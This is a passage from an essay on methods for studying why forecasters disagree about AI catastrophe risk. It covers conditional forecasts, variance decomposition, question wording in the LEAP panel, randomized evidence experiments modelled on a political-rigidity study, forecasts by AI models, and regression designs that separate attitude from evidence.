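Conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% if both happened. After about an hour with a slightly different version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. One person answered 90% and another answered 6%. With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could have come out differently by chance.

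The method's great advantage is that researchers can test it against later events. One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics' median forecast was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so its proof in November 2026 appears to resolve the question as yes, though a panel would have to confirm that AI supplied the key steps. The median concerned participant had expected to put AI risk at 20% if this happened and 23.75% if it didn't, while the median skeptic had expected to put it at 0.12% or 0.10%. Researchers could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts to see whether a breakthrough that astonished many observers changed their views as little as they had predicted. Other news since 2023 would complicate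 the comparison, but researchers could ask about that too.

### Splitting the spread into parts

Variance decomposition doesn't require people to imagine future evidence. It starts from the fact that a panel's forecasts can be spread out for two reasons, because each person is unsure and because people disagree. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

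To use this method, researchers need each person's range of possible outcomes as well as their best guess. Suppose Ann and Ben are forecasting annual economic growth, and both see a 50% chance of slow AI progress and a 50% chance of rapid progress.

| Expected growth | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Ben | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Average | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |

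Ann and Ben are each also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. Their overall forecasts lie 1 point either side of the average, which adds a variance of 1 for disagreement. The averages for the two scenarios lie half a point either side of 2.5%, which adds 0.25. The total is 5.25, of which 76% is individual uncertainty within a scenario, 19% is disagreement within a scenario and 5% is the difference between scenarios. The difference between scenarios would normally reflect people's beliefs about AI progress, but Ann and Ben have the same beliefs in this example.

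*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the total variance in LEAP's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used scenarios to separate the sources of disagreement among forecasters. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, first without assuming a scenario and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.

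Individual uncertainty made up 78.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth. Disagreement within a scenario about what AI will do to the economy made up 16.1%, about three times the 5.2% that came from differences between scenarios in the pace of AI progress. Some commentators had expected the pace of progress to matter more. The result resembles the finding that XPT forecasters agreed about the near future of AI but not about whether it would kill everyone.

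The 16.1% is the disagreement that remains when economists imagine the same AI. It includes differences in knowledge, theory and interpretation as well as disposition, and the decomposition can't separate them. One economist may have studied how long factories took to reorganize around electricity, while another may work with models in which AI speeds up research and so speeds up its own development. They may also fill in the scenario differently, since it describes what AI can do in 2030 but not how widely companies will use it or what it will be able to do by 2050. To separate disposition from the rest, the researchers would also have had to measure each person's attitudes and knowledge and check which of them predicted the differences.

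The decomposition can also make a huge disagreement about catastrophe look small. In 2023, the two camps' final median forecasts of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, so their odds differed by a factor of 208. Yet between two people with those forecasts, disagreement makes up only about 11% of the total variance. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of 20% adds a lot of individual uncertainty, and the difference between 0.12% and 1% has little effect on variance measured in percentage points. An even split on LEAP's questions is therefore little guide to how a similar panel would divide on extinction.

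### What a question about panelists measured

The results of a decomposition also depend on how people understood the question. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that description.

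The share of panelists a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from her probability of rapid progress. Suppose Ann gives unmistakably rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens. She expects 15% to choose it even if progress is more ordinary, because people interpret the descriptions differently. Her expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%. Reporting that share as her probability of rapid progress would more than double the 10% she gave.

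The same confusion can make people who agree about AI appear to disagree. If Ben also gives a 10% chance to unmistakably rapid progress but thinks only 5% of panelists would choose "rapid" otherwise, he should answer 14%. That is 9 points from Ann's answer, even though they agree entirely about AI. A researcher who treated their answers as probabilities in a variance decomposition would find disagreement about AI progress, when the two disagree only about how other panelists use words. The error could also hide a real disagreement if people with different beliefs about AI expected the panel to vote the same way.

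Organizers can eventually score predictions about a future vote, even though "rapid progress" is vague. They could keep this advantage and avoid the confusion by asking people separately for the chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" and for their own view. People would still have to guess how others will vote, but they could not mistake that question for one about their own view.

### Giving people evidence at random

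An experiment can show how people respond to evidence, rather than how they expect to. Researchers would measure disposition first, so that the evidence couldn't influence it, and then assign the evidence at random. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) is a good model, although its subject was politics. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are the most rigid. Researchers who had published in favor of each view designed the study together.

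The researchers began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity and agreed on only one, how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. They used a pretest with about 2,000 people to help choose balanced pairs of political statements, and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. One pair consisted of the claims that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each of the 6,181 participants in the two main studies saw one statement from each pair, chosen at random, and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read evidence supporting the statement and rated it again.

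Most people moved toward the evidence. In the first study, conservatives raised their ratings by 17.7 points on average and liberals by 20.4. In the second, the figures were 12.8 and 14.7. Across both studies, a person one standard deviation more conservative in general or on social issues moved about 1 point less. A person one standard deviation more extreme, in either direction, moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

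These effects are tiny. About a quarter of the variance in updating came from differences between participants, so some people updated more than others across several topics, but ideology explained very little of that difference. People making AI forecasts might also differ consistently in how they respond to evidence, for reasons that have little to do with whether they like technology.

The collaborators agreed on the size of the effects but not entirely on how to interpret them. They expected some scholars to see support for the theory that conservatives are more rigid, and others for the theory that liberals and conservatives are about equally rigid. Still, agreeing on the test before they saw the data had narrowed their disagreement considerably.

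The design has three weaknesses as a model for AI forecasts. Everyone read evidence in favor of the statement they had rated, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed without it. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. Bowes and colleagues also measured change in points on the 0–100 scale. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, evidence that moves one person from 50% to 70% should move another from 90% to only about 95.5%. The second person looks rigid because they move 5.5 points instead of 20, but the change in log-odds is the same. People with extreme politics may start with more extreme beliefs, which could produce part of the extremism effect. The researchers also ran models that adjusted for initial beliefs, but on the same scale.

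Finally, the study had no standard for how much people ought to change their views. Someone who barely reacts to a sentence about a university study may be stubborn, or may have good reason to doubt such studies.

An AI version could use evidence of known strength to set a standard for how much participants should change their forecasts. For example, one randomly assigned group might learn that a safety test has flagged a hypothetical AI system, and that the test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so everyone's log-odds that the system is dangerous should rise by about 0.7. A second group would get reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, and a third would read something irrelevant. The table shows three possible results, each with a different interpretation.

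| Hypothetical change in log-odds | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude affects only the prior: everyone | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Attitude colors the reading: people who like technology | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Attitude colors the reading: people who distrust technology | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| General reluctance to update: everyone | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the first case, attitude could strongly affect forecasts, but only through people's starting points. In the second case, the two groups would diverge even if they saw the same news, as readers did in the nanotechnology experiment. The last result would also show a disposition, but not an attitude toward technology.

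If the changes in people's forecasts had a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, such a study would need about 175 people who like technology and 175 who distrust it, all reading the same evidence, to detect a difference of 0.3 between the groups. The evidence would have a known likelihood ratio, unlike most real evidence about AI, and much of the real disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. Researchers could therefore add a second stage with genuine reports and ask each participant beforehand what likelihood ratio they would give to various findings. The researchers could then check whether participants kept to their own ratios after reading the reports.

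### Forecasts by AI models

AI models might seem to offer a comparison free of human temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a dashboard of forecasts by several of the most advanced models. Every week, each model searches the web and gives probabilities for AI catastrophes, biological and cyber threats and other harms, with a short rationale and its main sources. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. According to the institute, the best models are close to superforecasters in accuracy on ForecastBench, a forecasting test.

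Researchers can give a model a set of documents, record its forecast, and start again with different documents and no memory of the first set. They can repeat this hundreds of times, which is impossible with people because they remember what they have read. If a collection of safety research raises a model's forecast from 1% to 2%, and a collection of skeptical essays lowers it from 1% to 0.5%, each has changed the log-odds by about 0.7. Researchers could then compare those changes with how much the same documents change people's forecasts.

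The comparison doesn't provide a neutral standard, though, because a model may have stable tendencies that we would call a disposition in a person. A model's prior comes from its training data, and if worried people wrote most of the detailed discussions of AI catastrophe, its prior may be higher as a result. Developers then train models further to produce answers that evaluators prefer, which might favor cautious and moderate numbers. Instructions can also change the forecast. Suppose a model gives 1% when told to answer as a careful forecaster and 4% when told to answer as a safety researcher. The change in instructions has moved its log-odds by 1.4, twice the effect of the documents in the example above.

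Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, found a related weakness in economics when they compared the judgments of 15 language models with 45,983 responses by leading economists to 885 statements. The models usually took the same side as the expert consensus, but their performance depended on how densely the training data covered a subject and was worse where the experts disagreed. Experts disagree a great deal about AI catastrophe, so models' judgments about it probably deserve less trust than usual.

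Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train them on much of the same text. A model that searches the web may find the XPT or LEAP medians and stay close to them, so that its forecast partly repeats the human ones. For models, as for superforecasters, good scores on short-run questions provide little evidence that forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

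Forecasts made by AI models would be most useful here for finding out which inputs matter. If models from several developers gave similar forecasts under every assigned persona but changed them a lot after reading certain documents, those documents would be good candidates for an experiment with people. If the forecasts instead varied with the persona and changed little with the documents, that would show that a forecaster's answer can depend largely on its setup, even with unlimited time to read.

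### Testing attitude against evidence

To compare attitude and evidence directly, researchers would have to put both into one analysis. A regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several predictors at once, could take this form:

log-odds of forecast = a + b × attitude + c × evidence + d × (attitude × evidence) + remainder

Attitude is a person's score on a scale of how much they like technology in general, in standard deviations from the average. In an experiment, evidence is 1 for people who received alarming findings and 0 for people who received something irrelevant. The coefficient b measures how much forecasts differ with attitude among people who didn't receive the findings, and c measures the effect of the findings on someone with an average attitude. The interaction coefficient, d, measures how much that effect depends on attitude.

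Suppose a is −4, b is −0.5, c is 0.7 and d is −0.3.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Irrelevant reading | Alarming findings |
|---|---|---|
| Likes technology (one standard deviation above average) | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Distrusts technology (one standard deviation below) | 2.9% | 7.6% |

In this made-up case, attitude affects both people's initial forecasts and how much they revise them. To interpret the difference in revisions, the researchers would also need a group that received reassuring findings. If people who like technology revised their forecasts more than others in response to reassurance, their attitude would be biasing how they read evidence. If they revised less in response to both kinds of findings, they would just be harder to persuade.

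In an experiment, it means little that attitude explains more of the variance in forecasts than evidence does, or the reverse, because the researchers decide how much evidence to provide. Five minutes of reading might explain almost nothing, while a three-month course might explain a lot. It would be more useful to measure the two against each other, for example by estimating how many hours of reading shift a forecast as much as one standard deviation of attitude does.

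An experiment would also miss what people had read before it began, which presumably shaped their forecasts more than anything a researcher could give them. Measures of that earlier exposure contain a good deal of error. Suppose attitude and exposure each have a true correlation of 0.3 with forecasts, so that each explains 9% of the variance. Suppose also that 90% of the variation in attitude scores is real, but only half of the variation in exposure scores is. Attitude will then appear to explain 8.1% of the variance and exposure 4.5%, and an analyst who ignores measurement error would conclude that attitude matters nearly twice as much.

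If people's attitudes are related to what they read, and their reading is measured badly, some of the effect of reading will appear in the regression as an effect of attitude. The estimated interaction between attitude and reading will be the least accurate, because the interaction term multiplies two noisy scores. Researchers could reduce the error by testing people's knowledge of the best arguments on both sides instead of asking what they had heard of, by testing it twice, and by using a statistical model that allows for the remaining noise. They should also control for each person's estimates of rare events with known frequencies, to account for how that person tends to judge small probabilities.

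Better measurement would not solve reverse causation. If worry about AI has turned some people against technology, b will partly measure the effect of the forecast on the attitude. Asking only about other technologies, such as vaccines and nuclear power, would help but might not be enough if the distrust had spread to them. LEAP could do better because it surveys the same people repeatedly. If it added a short attitude scale to one wave, researchers could check whether the scores predicted how panelists' forecasts changed after later events, which could not have caused the earlier attitudes. This would show how attitude affects the response to news, but not where the original differences in forecasts came from.

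The most direct test would be to change people's attitudes. In the experiments on the affect heuristic, information about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky. Researchers could have a random half of their participants read about another technology, such as vaccines, that turned out better than its critics feared, and then ask all of them to forecast AI risk. A difference between the two groups' forecasts would show that attitudes can affect them, provided that participants didn't treat the history of vaccines as evidence about AI, which some reasonably might. If there were no difference, the most likely explanation would be that a few minutes of reading is too little to change a long-held attitude.
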